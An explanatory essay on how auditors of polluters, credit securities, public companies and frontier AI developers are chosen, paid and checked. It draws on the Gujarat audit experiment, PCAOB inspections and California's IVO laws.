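A principal might find it hard to ignore a complaint after reading it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the noise when collecting the answers. A survey of employees could randomly change about 10% of "no" answers to "yes", and the principal could then investigate half of the companies with a "yes". This produces the rates in the third row, and an employee whose answer leaked could plausibly blame the software.

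Silence can also mislead the principal about how much misconduct there is. One study of the auction site eBay found that 99.1% of feedback was positive, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute to fear of retaliation. To learn more, a principal can raise both investigation rates while keeping their ratio constant. In the model, a company that keeps misbehaving then gets the same reports as before, so any change in reports comes from companies that have changed their behaviour. If the principal doubles both rates and complaints fall from 12% of companies to 7%, at least 5% of companies must have stopped misbehaving.

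Some complaints are malicious, and deniability protects the people who make them as well as honest whistleblowers. Investigating companies more routinely can increase misconduct if the investigations are costly for innocent companies, because companies then gain less from behaving well.

Perhaps five people at an AI developer know that a colleague altered a test result. If investigators ask for that one file, the company will suspect those five of reporting it, even if visits are routine. To protect the source, investigators would have to ask for a batch of similar files on every visit, whether or not anyone had complained.

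## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A company that chooses its own auditor may not need to bribe the auditor, because it can hire a more lenient one next year. Most auditors work under this threat. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat.

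### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditors. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

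These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of these backchecks, but the visits were unannounced.

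In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also did backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
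| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, while backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers that looked compliant without attracting attention. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than taking a measurement. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, though the table shows that some still did.

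### The same auditors, paid differently

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the result arose because more honest auditors signed up for the new system, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. They used auditor fixed effects, a statistical adjustment that compares each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The result therefore can't come from an unusually honest firm that worked only under the new system.

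With this adjustment, readings in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, compared with 15 points without it. The same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired and checked them. Higher income alone is unlikely to have made auditors more honest, since a firm would have had the extra money while auditing both groups. When the comparison uses only readings with a matching backcheck, the adjusted estimate is still in the same direction, but there are too few readings to rule out chance.

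About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Better audits raised the chance of detection for everyone, but only the worst polluters expected a serious sanction. A few very high readings at plants under the old system also increase the estimated average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate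 fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought the high readings were genuine.

They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. That calculation relies on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution and leaves out some of the cost of reducing it.

### Why the parts can't be separated

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them at once and there were too few plants to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the reforms would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would still have a reason to skip them. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still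 skip the tests.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the pay affected reporting, but every auditor in the group became eligible at the same time, so something else may have contributed.

Accuracy pay alone probably wasn't enough to get auditors to take the measurements. Taking them cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees, but the highest pay was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. An auditor who invented every number and ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy would have kept 35,000 rupees, compared with 26,500 for one who measured everything and ranked in the top half. Those who measured anyway may have worried about losing future work or their certification, or may have been willing to do the job properly once someone paid for it.

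### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues treat backchecks as a substitute for Rahman's planted shirking. Pollution varies from plant to plant and day to day, so an auditor can't guess the right reading. A second team can also measure the same chimney with the same method at low cost. The biggest obstacle to copying the experiment in AI is that a second team may not be able to measure the risk at all.

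Some AI audit findings would be easy to backcheck. A second team could rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model, or confirm that a required filter was on. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. If a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, repeating one in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit, which a large developer could afford.

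A mismatch is harder to interpret when the audit is an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and a competent, honest team has a 60% chance of finding it. Two such teams will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A regulator that cut an auditor's pay after each disagreement would mostly be punishing bad luck. In Gujarat, chance errors could average out over many readings, but an AI auditor might complete only a few audits a year.

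Some claims may not rest on a measurement that a second auditor could repeat. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying AI safety claims, points out that a company can satisfy a law with its own documents and internal reviews even when an independent verifier would struggle to check the underlying claim. If a developer says its model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a second auditor can criticise the reasoning but can't measure the true probability.

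The Gujarat experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. AI has only a few qualified firms, so the auditor and the backchecker would probably already know each other. An auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems, so drawing a new one every year could be wasteful. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods.

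### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies also depended on the organisations they judged. Banks packaged loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate how risky these were. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl recounts that when an agency's employee thought a security didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but one that insisted on accurate ratings would still have lost business.

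Two 2011 studies support the idea that payment influenced credit ratings, although neither was a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency could have produced better ratings than it sold. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

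Competition can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a risky security an AAA rating 20% of the time, independently of the others. A bank that consults three agencies and uses the best rating will get an AAA for a risky security 49% of the time. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning three safety evaluations and publishing only the most favourable.

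In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which banks had to pay them upfront. An agency paid this way is under less pressure to give a good rating to get paid for the current job, but it still has a reason to please the bank if it wants the next one.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that competition between private regulators can work if the government controls what they must achieve. Hadfield is an academic, while Clark works at Anthropic, whose models such regulators would check. They had already set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would specify outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators able to deliver them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which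 one and switch to another. The regulator could set requirements and collect fines, and would risk losing its licence if it failed to achieve the government's outcomes.

Their example for frontier AI is testing whether a model could help people make biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would decide which companies' methods give high confidence that a model doesn't add to what non-state attackers could already do. The group would keep reviewing those methods as the technology changed.

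Hadfield and Clark want a market because they doubt that governments will build the testing technology themselves. A private firm that invents a faster or cheaper test can win customers with it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their work, also suggests that competition between private bodies could uncover better ways to govern AI.

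Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes a similar system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), the type of auditor covered by California's SB 813. In Scholl's summary, developers would choose whether to take part, and those certified by an IVO would get partial protection from liability. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would keep technical facts separate from political choices.

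Scholl replies that IVOs would do the minimum the government required and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Someone buying a building usually wants it to meet the fire code, but a company buying an AI service might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, especially if other people would bear much of the harm. He also notes that punishment can come too late and be too small to matter. Penalties for the credit-rating agencies came only years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

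Hadfield and Clark's best answer is that private regulators are supposed to compete on cost, not on how well they protect the public, because every licensed regulator has to meet the same standard. A developer that switches to a cheaper regulator should therefore pay less without weakening the public's protection. To make the threat of losing a licence believable, Hadfield and Clark would have the government keep several regulators in business, possibly by limiting each one's market share.

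This answer works best when bad outcomes are common enough to count. If cars overseen by one private regulator have 200 accidents a year and a similar fleet under another has 100, the government will soon notice. But if a lax AI verifier leaves a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and a strict one leaves 0.5%, the lax verifier has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe and the strict one has a 95% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would have almost no evidence about which verifier was better.

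For rare catastrophes, then, the government has to judge the verifiers' methods, as the expert group in the biological weapons example would. To do this, it would need some of the scarce expertise that the market was meant to supply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes IVOs as a potential alternative to companies evaluating themselves, but warns that poorly designed IVOs could be captured.

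Scholl also rejects random assignment, a remedy discussed for the credit-rating agencies, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That objection seems too strong, because auditors in Gujarat still competed on accuracy in the second year, even though they couldn't win clients by being lenient. An AI regulator could split 100 audits among three firms, giving them 50, 30 and 20 according to how well their earlier reports had held up, and still draw at random which developers each firm audits. A firm with a better test would earn more without having to please a developer. The regulator would need a fair way to score the auditors, and for open-ended searches, testing whether they find planted flaws might work better than backchecks.

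### Why a bounty can drive out good auditors

A government that pays auditors itself still has to decide what to reward. Bova et al (2024), in *Both eyes open*, show how paying for each violation found could fail. In their model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. In the main example, auditors that invest catch 60% of unsafe companies, and those that don't catch none. The investment costs 1 unit more than the auditor can recover from clients, and the government can't directly see who has made it.

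AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety work lets a company move faster than its rivals but risks a disaster. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good.

Bova et al. compare two ways to pay auditors. "Adversarial" incentives pay auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies. "Vigilant" incentives pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows what auditors earn when the payment is 1.2.

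| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, a good auditor makes companies behave safely and then earns nothing, because it has nobody to catch. It has still paid for its tools, so poor auditors do better. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor collects nothing when every company is safe. Once good auditors give up, companies stop behaving safely.

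With vigilant incentives, a good auditor gets paid for deterring violations. In the last row it earns 0.2, while a poor auditor loses its payment because the company behaves unsafely and the auditor misses it.

Bova et al assume that auditors and companies usually copy more successful peers and very occasionally try something else. Under this assumption, the bounty produces almost only poor auditors and unsafe companies when the risk is in the range where society wants safety but companies wouldn't choose it. Vigilant incentives produce many more good auditors, though not permanently. If companies become safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors stop investing and unsafe behaviour can return. Replacing even 20% of the vigilant incentive with a bounty destabilises the good outcome.

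The bounty fails because companies see the auditor's quality before they act. In the earlier inspection game, a larger reward for catches reduced violations because the company had to guess whether an inspection was coming. If companies couldn't observe quality here, a bounty of 5 would make investment worthwhile whenever more than a third of companies were unsafe, since 5 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 1. Some auditors would then invest, and violations could settle at about a third. A developer that works closely with its auditor for months will probably learn how good the auditor is, which makes the bounty's failure in the model more relevant to AI.

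Vigilant incentives require the government to find out what auditors missed, which is difficult. The table assumes it always does. If it discovers only one missed violation in five, a poor auditor keeps its payment 80% of the time, and the payment has to exceed 5, instead of 1, to make good auditing worthwhile. If good tools added $1 million to the cost of each audit, the government would have to pay more than $5 million per audit. Bova et al. therefore say the government needs a strong capacity to monitor AI companies independently.

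Bova et al also find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would reduce risk more than the private auditors, but would slow companies down more often when the risks are low, because it always monitors closely. These results come from a theoretical model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which doesn't include bribery or collusion. When they cut the number of companies to ten, which is closer to the frontier AI industry, vigilant incentives worked less well.

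Gujarat's scheme of paying auditors for accuracy avoided the problem with bounties in another way. An auditor could earn the top rate for correctly reporting a clean factory, so the reward didn't disappear when factories stopped polluting.

### Whose money?

The source of the money also affects which abuses are likely. The table compares five possible payers for AI audits.

| Who pays | Abuse the arrangement invites | What would limit it |
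|---|---|---|
| The developer | Lenient reports to win the next contract | Someone else chooses the auditor and sets the fee |
| A pool funded by a levy on developers | Shirking on a flat fee, or favouritism in handing out work | Backchecks and random assignment |
| An insurer | Ignoring harm that the policy doesn't cover | High coverage limits and publication of the findings |
| The state | Political pressure to clear or to punish a particular company | Protected budgets and published criteria |
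| Philanthropy | Findings that suit the donors | Several donors and a duty to publish every result |

The pooled levy has the best evidence because it most resembles the Gujarat reform, though there the researchers raised the money themselves. It need not be expensive. Suppose ten developers each need two audits a year at $1 million per audit, and a second team repeats one audit in five at the same price. The total is $24 million, or $2.4 million per developer, which is about 0.01% of turnover for a company with sales of $20 billion. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, paying from a pool does little good if companies can still shop for a favourable auditor. Whoever assigns the work could also sell assignments, such as an easy client for a favoured firm, so outsiders should be able to verify the draw.

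An insurer has a financial reason to find out whether a developer is careful, but only up to the amount it might have to pay. A payout limit has the same effect as a company's limited assets in the earlier example of a $1 billion accident. If the policy pays at most $100 million, an audit that halves the 1% annual risk saves the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer won't spend $1 million on it. Insurers competing for a large developer's business may also hesitate to demand audits the developer doesn't want.

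State funding frees the auditor from depending on the developer for money, but not from political pressure. A government that wants a national company to win a contract might press the auditor to approve its model quickly, and an official with a grudge against a developer could order repeated audits. A government can also cut an agency's budget without anyone accusing the agency of bad work.

Donors can pay for audits that no company or government would commission. But an auditor may feel pressure to report alarming results if its funders worry about catastrophe, or to stay quiet if they own shares in a developer. Donors can also lose interest, and an auditor with six months of funding left might find it hard to turn down a contract from a developer.

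## What did inspecting financial auditors achieve?

In the United States, a public body has inspected private financial auditors for more than twenty years. It exists because of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after concealing large debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees from the company. At the time, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte's review, published a month after the bankruptcy, passed Andersen. Hurwicz's circle of guards, who also monitor one another, raises roughly the same concern.

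Congress replaced this arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### How an inspection works

The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) explains that the board picks some audits at random and others because they look risky, for instance because the client has large operations in emerging markets. The audit firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers, interview the staff and let the firm respond before they report a deficiency.

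A deficiency means the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. For example, an auditor that never checked a warehouse has done a deficient audit even if all the stock is there.

| Type of finding | When the public sees it |
|---|---|
| Deficiencies in particular audits (Part I) | In the inspection report, which doesn't name the client |
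| Weaknesses in the firm's quality controls (Part II) | Only if the firm hasn't fixed them within 12 months |
| Investigations of serious violations | After a settlement or a final decision |

Because the board looks for risky audits to inspect, the deficiency rate it reports is probably higher than the rate for all audits. Suppose 20% of audits are risky, and 50% of those are deficient, compared with 10% of the rest. The deficiency rate for all audits is then 18%, but if inspectors take 80% of their sample from the risky group, they will report 42%.

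The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee. Public companies paid $280.3 million of the $306.0 million fee for 2026, and securities brokers and dealers paid the rest, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The fee is similar to the pooled levy that might pay for AI audits, but it funds checks on the auditors rather than the audits themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*.

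### Did audits improve?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because every auditor of a public company in the United States is subject to them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The board is also supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients list shares in the United States, but some governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used the auditors in those countries as a comparison group.

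Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's controls over its accounts. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. Lamoreaux found that, before inspections began, these auditors did not observably differ from those the board couldn't inspect. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

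The similar starting point makes it unlikely that the countries open to inspection had better auditors all along, but something else could have changed in those countries at the same time. Auditors who expect an inspection may also issue more warnings, including to healthy companies, just to protect themselves.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) answers the second problem better. In the United States, auditors of all but the smallest public companies must give an opinion on the client's internal controls. Between 2005 and 2009, adverse opinions became rarer, while more companies with materially wrong accounts received clean opinions. In 2010 the board told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

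DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms for which inspectors reported many such deficiencies with firms for which they reported few, and followed each over time. Their method removes any permanent difference between firms and any change that affected all firms in a given year. If one firm's adverse opinions rose from 3% of clients to 5% after a bad inspection, and those of a firm with an unchanged record rose from 3% to 4%, the method would credit the inspection with one percentage point. (These percentages are invented.)

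Audit firms with more reported deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts really were misstated. That last detail matters because an auditor can look strict by criticising everyone. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 clients, 50 of them with misstated accounts, and issues ten more adverse opinions than last year. The audits have probably improved if those ten go to the 50, but investors may be worse off than before if all ten go to the other 950. The firms also charged more, which suggests they did more work, but we can't tell from this comparison whether that work was worth the higher fees.

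### Better audits or better paperwork?

Auditors are often unimpressed by the inspections. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors argued that inspectors lacked expertise and mostly recorded differences of professional judgment. The board replied that it reports a deficiency only when an auditor failed to obtain sufficient evidence, not over reasonable disagreements.

The auditors' complaint has some support. DeFond and Lennox acknowledge in their working paper that none of the deficiencies in the sample showed that an auditor had missed an existing material weakness. A firm could respond to such findings by documenting the same work more fully. And since the board doesn't choose audits purely at random, fixing the ones it criticised might do little for the firm's other clients.

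But better paperwork alone wouldn't explain why more companies with misstated accounts received adverse opinions. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) also counts against the complaint. It studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used auditors registered with the board. The board doesn't inspect these companies' audits, so an audit firm gains little by tidying the files, but the audits still improved after the auditor's first inspection. The inspections seem to have changed how audit firms worked, even if many individual findings concerned documentation.

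It is less clear that clients punish bad auditors. Earlier research found little evidence that American companies switch auditors after a critical report. Investors may pay more attention. *The association between PCAOB inspection reports and seasoned equity offering discounting* finds that, among audit firms inspected every three years, clients of those with deficiencies sell new shares at larger discounts. But weaker companies may hire weaker auditors, so the auditors may not be the cause of the larger discounts.

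### This year's inspection and next year's reputation

An audit firm has two reasons to work hard. Inspectors might find a deficiency this year, and a bad record may bring closer scrutiny later. Liu and Matsuno built a model to separate the two. It uses the idea behind Harrington's watch list, with auditors on the list.

In the model, an audit firm chooses high or low effort. The chance of a published deficiency is *q* × π, where π is the chance that the work is deficient and *q* is the chance that inspectors then detect and report it. In Liu and Matsuno's made-up example, high effort costs the firm 0.5 and a published deficiency costs it 2. The chance of deficient work is 60% with low effort and 20% with high effort.

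Suppose *q* is 27% for every firm. High effort then reduces the expected cost of a published deficiency by 0.27 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 2 = 0.216. That is less than 0.5, but high effort costs some firms less, so about 43% of firms choose it.

Suppose *q* is 23% for firms whose last inspection was clean and 90% for the others. For a firm with a clean record, the threat of this year's inspection creates an incentive for high effort of only 0.184. But keeping the clean record would leave the firm 0.542 better off next year, and high effort makes it 0.23 × 0.4 = 9.2 percentage points more likely to do so. With next year's payoffs discounted by 5%, this adds 0.95 × 0.092 × 0.542 = 0.047 to the incentive, or about a fifth of the total of 0.231.

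The next table gives Liu and Matsuno's totals over two periods, with the second period discounted.

| Policy | Monitoring | Effort | Published deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every firm | 0.526 | 0.837 | 0.225 |
| Stricter after a bad inspection | 0.511 | 0.846 | 0.215 |

Treating firms with bad records more strictly produces slightly more effort with slightly less monitoring. The drop in deficiencies found overstates the improvement, because inspectors who monitor less also find less. The share of firms whose work is actually deficient falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, from 42.8%. A clean record would be worth more to a firm that expected to face inspections for decades.

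These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of how real auditors behave. Liu and Matsuno's paper is a proposal written before they ran the estimation, for which they plan to use inspection results and audit hours. Hours are an imperfect guide to effort. If 55% of firms appear to work hard and hours classify firms correctly 70% of the time, the true share is (0.55 − 0.30)/0.40, or 62.5%. If hours classify firms correctly 80% of the time, the true share is about 58%. Liu and Matsuno can't determine the accuracy from the data, so they will have to assume a figure and test how much their results depend on it.

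### The stolen inspection lists

Inspections lose much of their value if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in inspections. Starting in 2015, it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, through former board employees who had joined KPMG and a contact still at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered the files for some of those audits. KPMG admitted these facts in a 2019 settlement with the SEC and paid $50 million.

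If a firm does 1,000 audits and the board inspects 50, the firm has to do all of them properly to be safe, unless it has the list of which 50 will be inspected. With the list it can concentrate on those, and the inspection results then give the board no information about the other 950. The firm's published deficiency rate would improve, and so would the record that determines how closely the board watches it.

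The leak lasted nearly two years and ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received advance notice reported it. The inspections hadn't exposed it. The board could have made the leaked list less useful by selecting some audits at the last minute, or by telling fewer people which audits it had selected. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams, including exams that an earlier SEC order had required because of audit failures. A regulator that orders training as a remedy may also have to check for cheating on the exams.

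### An audit firm that didn't audit

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, had hundreds of clients. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of failing to follow the board's standards in its work for more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

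More than three years passed between the first of these filings and the ban. There were about 50 affected filings a month, so catching the firm a year earlier would have spared investors roughly 600 of them. The case also shows that inspections that rely on working papers can miss misconduct, because a firm can fabricate records of work it never did. Inspectors could catch this by comparing each year's file with the previous year's, or by asking the client whether the recorded meetings happened.

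The fines come to about $9,300 per filing. If the firm saved more than that on each filing by skipping the work, the fines alone would not have deterred it even if it had been certain to be caught, so the ban was probably the more serious penalty.

The inspection system has built-in delays. An auditor who is inspected every three years and stops doing the work at a random moment has 18 months on average before the next inspection. The inspectors then write a report, and the firm gets another year to fix its quality controls before the public learns of their flaws. An investigation can take longer. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has said that audit firms try to "slow roll" the board's cases because the cases stay confidential until they end, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

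### The board in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in that kind of bill. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members and kept one member of the old board, as Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) reports.

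The board still has its powers to inspect and discipline auditors, but it has less money. Its budget fell from about $400 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut for 2027, which the SEC had not yet approved in November. The board expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier, according to PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. As of August, it also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

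One board member says in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspections will focus more on firms' quality control systems, and enforcement will focus more on significant violations. This may be a sensible use of a smaller budget, but the BF Borgers case shows the risk of relying on a firm's own account of how it works.

Plotnick (2026) reports in *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* that in September a federal court ruled for the board in a case that arose from its disciplinary proceedings against two auditors. In November the board split its enforcement division into five units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*. Despite that unit's name, the board has authority over audits of public companies, brokers and dealers,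 but not over safety audits of AI models.

The SEC has been building its own team to pursue auditors. Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* (2026) says accounting and auditing enforcement actions fell by roughly 68% in 2025, amid staff departures and changed priorities. The SEC's team could make up for the board's cuts if it brings more cases than the board gives up. But each agency could also come to expect the other to act.

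### What an AI audit board could copy

A board overseeing AI auditors could copy much of this design. It could register the auditors, charge developers a compulsory fee, and decide without consulting anyone involved which audits to examine. It could also watch auditors with bad records more closely and bar those who fabricate work.

The board would have to examine a larger share of AI audits because there are so few. In the earlier example of ten developers with two audits each, examining one audit in five would mean four a year. If 10% of audits were deficient, the board would have a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if its inspectors never missed a deficiency. Examining all 20 would cut that chance to 12%. At $1 million each, that would cost $20 million, less than 6% of the PCAOB's proposed budget for 2027.

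The PCAOB's 12-month grace period would also be too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times before it ends. An AI board would need to publish serious weaknesses within weeks. Leaks like the one at KPMG may be harder to prevent, because specialists are scarce and a long ban on moving between the board and the auditors could leave the board short of staff.

A more basic obstacle is the lack of settled standards for AI audits. PCAOB inspectors can call a financial audit deficient because detailed rules describe the evidence an auditor needs. Even so, the board has no formal definition of audit quality, and in 2026 one of its members asked the public whether it should adopt one, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Experts still disagree about how many hours of testing, or how much access to an AI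 model, would justify concluding that it is safe. An inspector could show that an auditor never opened the test logs, but would find it much harder to show that an auditor who spent three weeks looking for dangerous behaviour should have spent six.

AI audits also have no close equivalent of a restatement, a company's public correction of accounts that turned out to be wrong. Restatements help inspectors and researchers identify bad audits afterwards, and DeFond and Lennox's most convincing result depends on knowing which accounts were misstated. If an AI audit misses a dangerous ability, the ability may go unnoticed for years, or until somebody uses it to cause harm.

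A legislature could create a partial substitute by requiring developers to publish a correction whenever they learn that an audited safety claim was false. The same duty could apply when outside researchers find a flaw soon after a clean audit. The board could then count how often each auditor had approved claims that later needed correcting. Developers would have a reason not to look for their own mistakes, just as companies have a reason not to look for errors that would force them to restate their accounts, so the board would still need to reopen some old audits at random.

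## Who audits frontier AI developers now, and who checks those auditors?

No body oversees AI auditors the way the PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies. As of early December 2026, a handful of organisations, most of them small nonprofits, examine frontier developers under contracts they negotiate with those developers. California has passed laws on who may do this work, but their main rules haven't taken effect, and stricter California and federal rules are still proposals.

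### What the laws require

| Instrument | Status | Who needs an audit | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | Nobody; developers can volunteer | An IVO designated by the state |
| California's AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody | A registered auditor |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories with the riskiest general-purpose models, with exceptions | Independent external evaluators |
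| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The largest AI companies | An independent organisation |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An external auditor or evaluator |

California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq. Under SB 813, an auditor that wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, so an IVO sees only what its client agrees to show it. A developer that hires one gets some help in court. If somebody sues over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, according to Mondaq. Each IVO must report every year on its methods,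 its governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 May 2027 and to set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53, the state's earlier law, instead relies on developers to disclose how they manage risks and lets government bodies verify their claims. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. If California was the first to regulate auditors, Illinois has no comparable register.

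The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the call for outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal. The code doesn't create a body to inspect the evaluators. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

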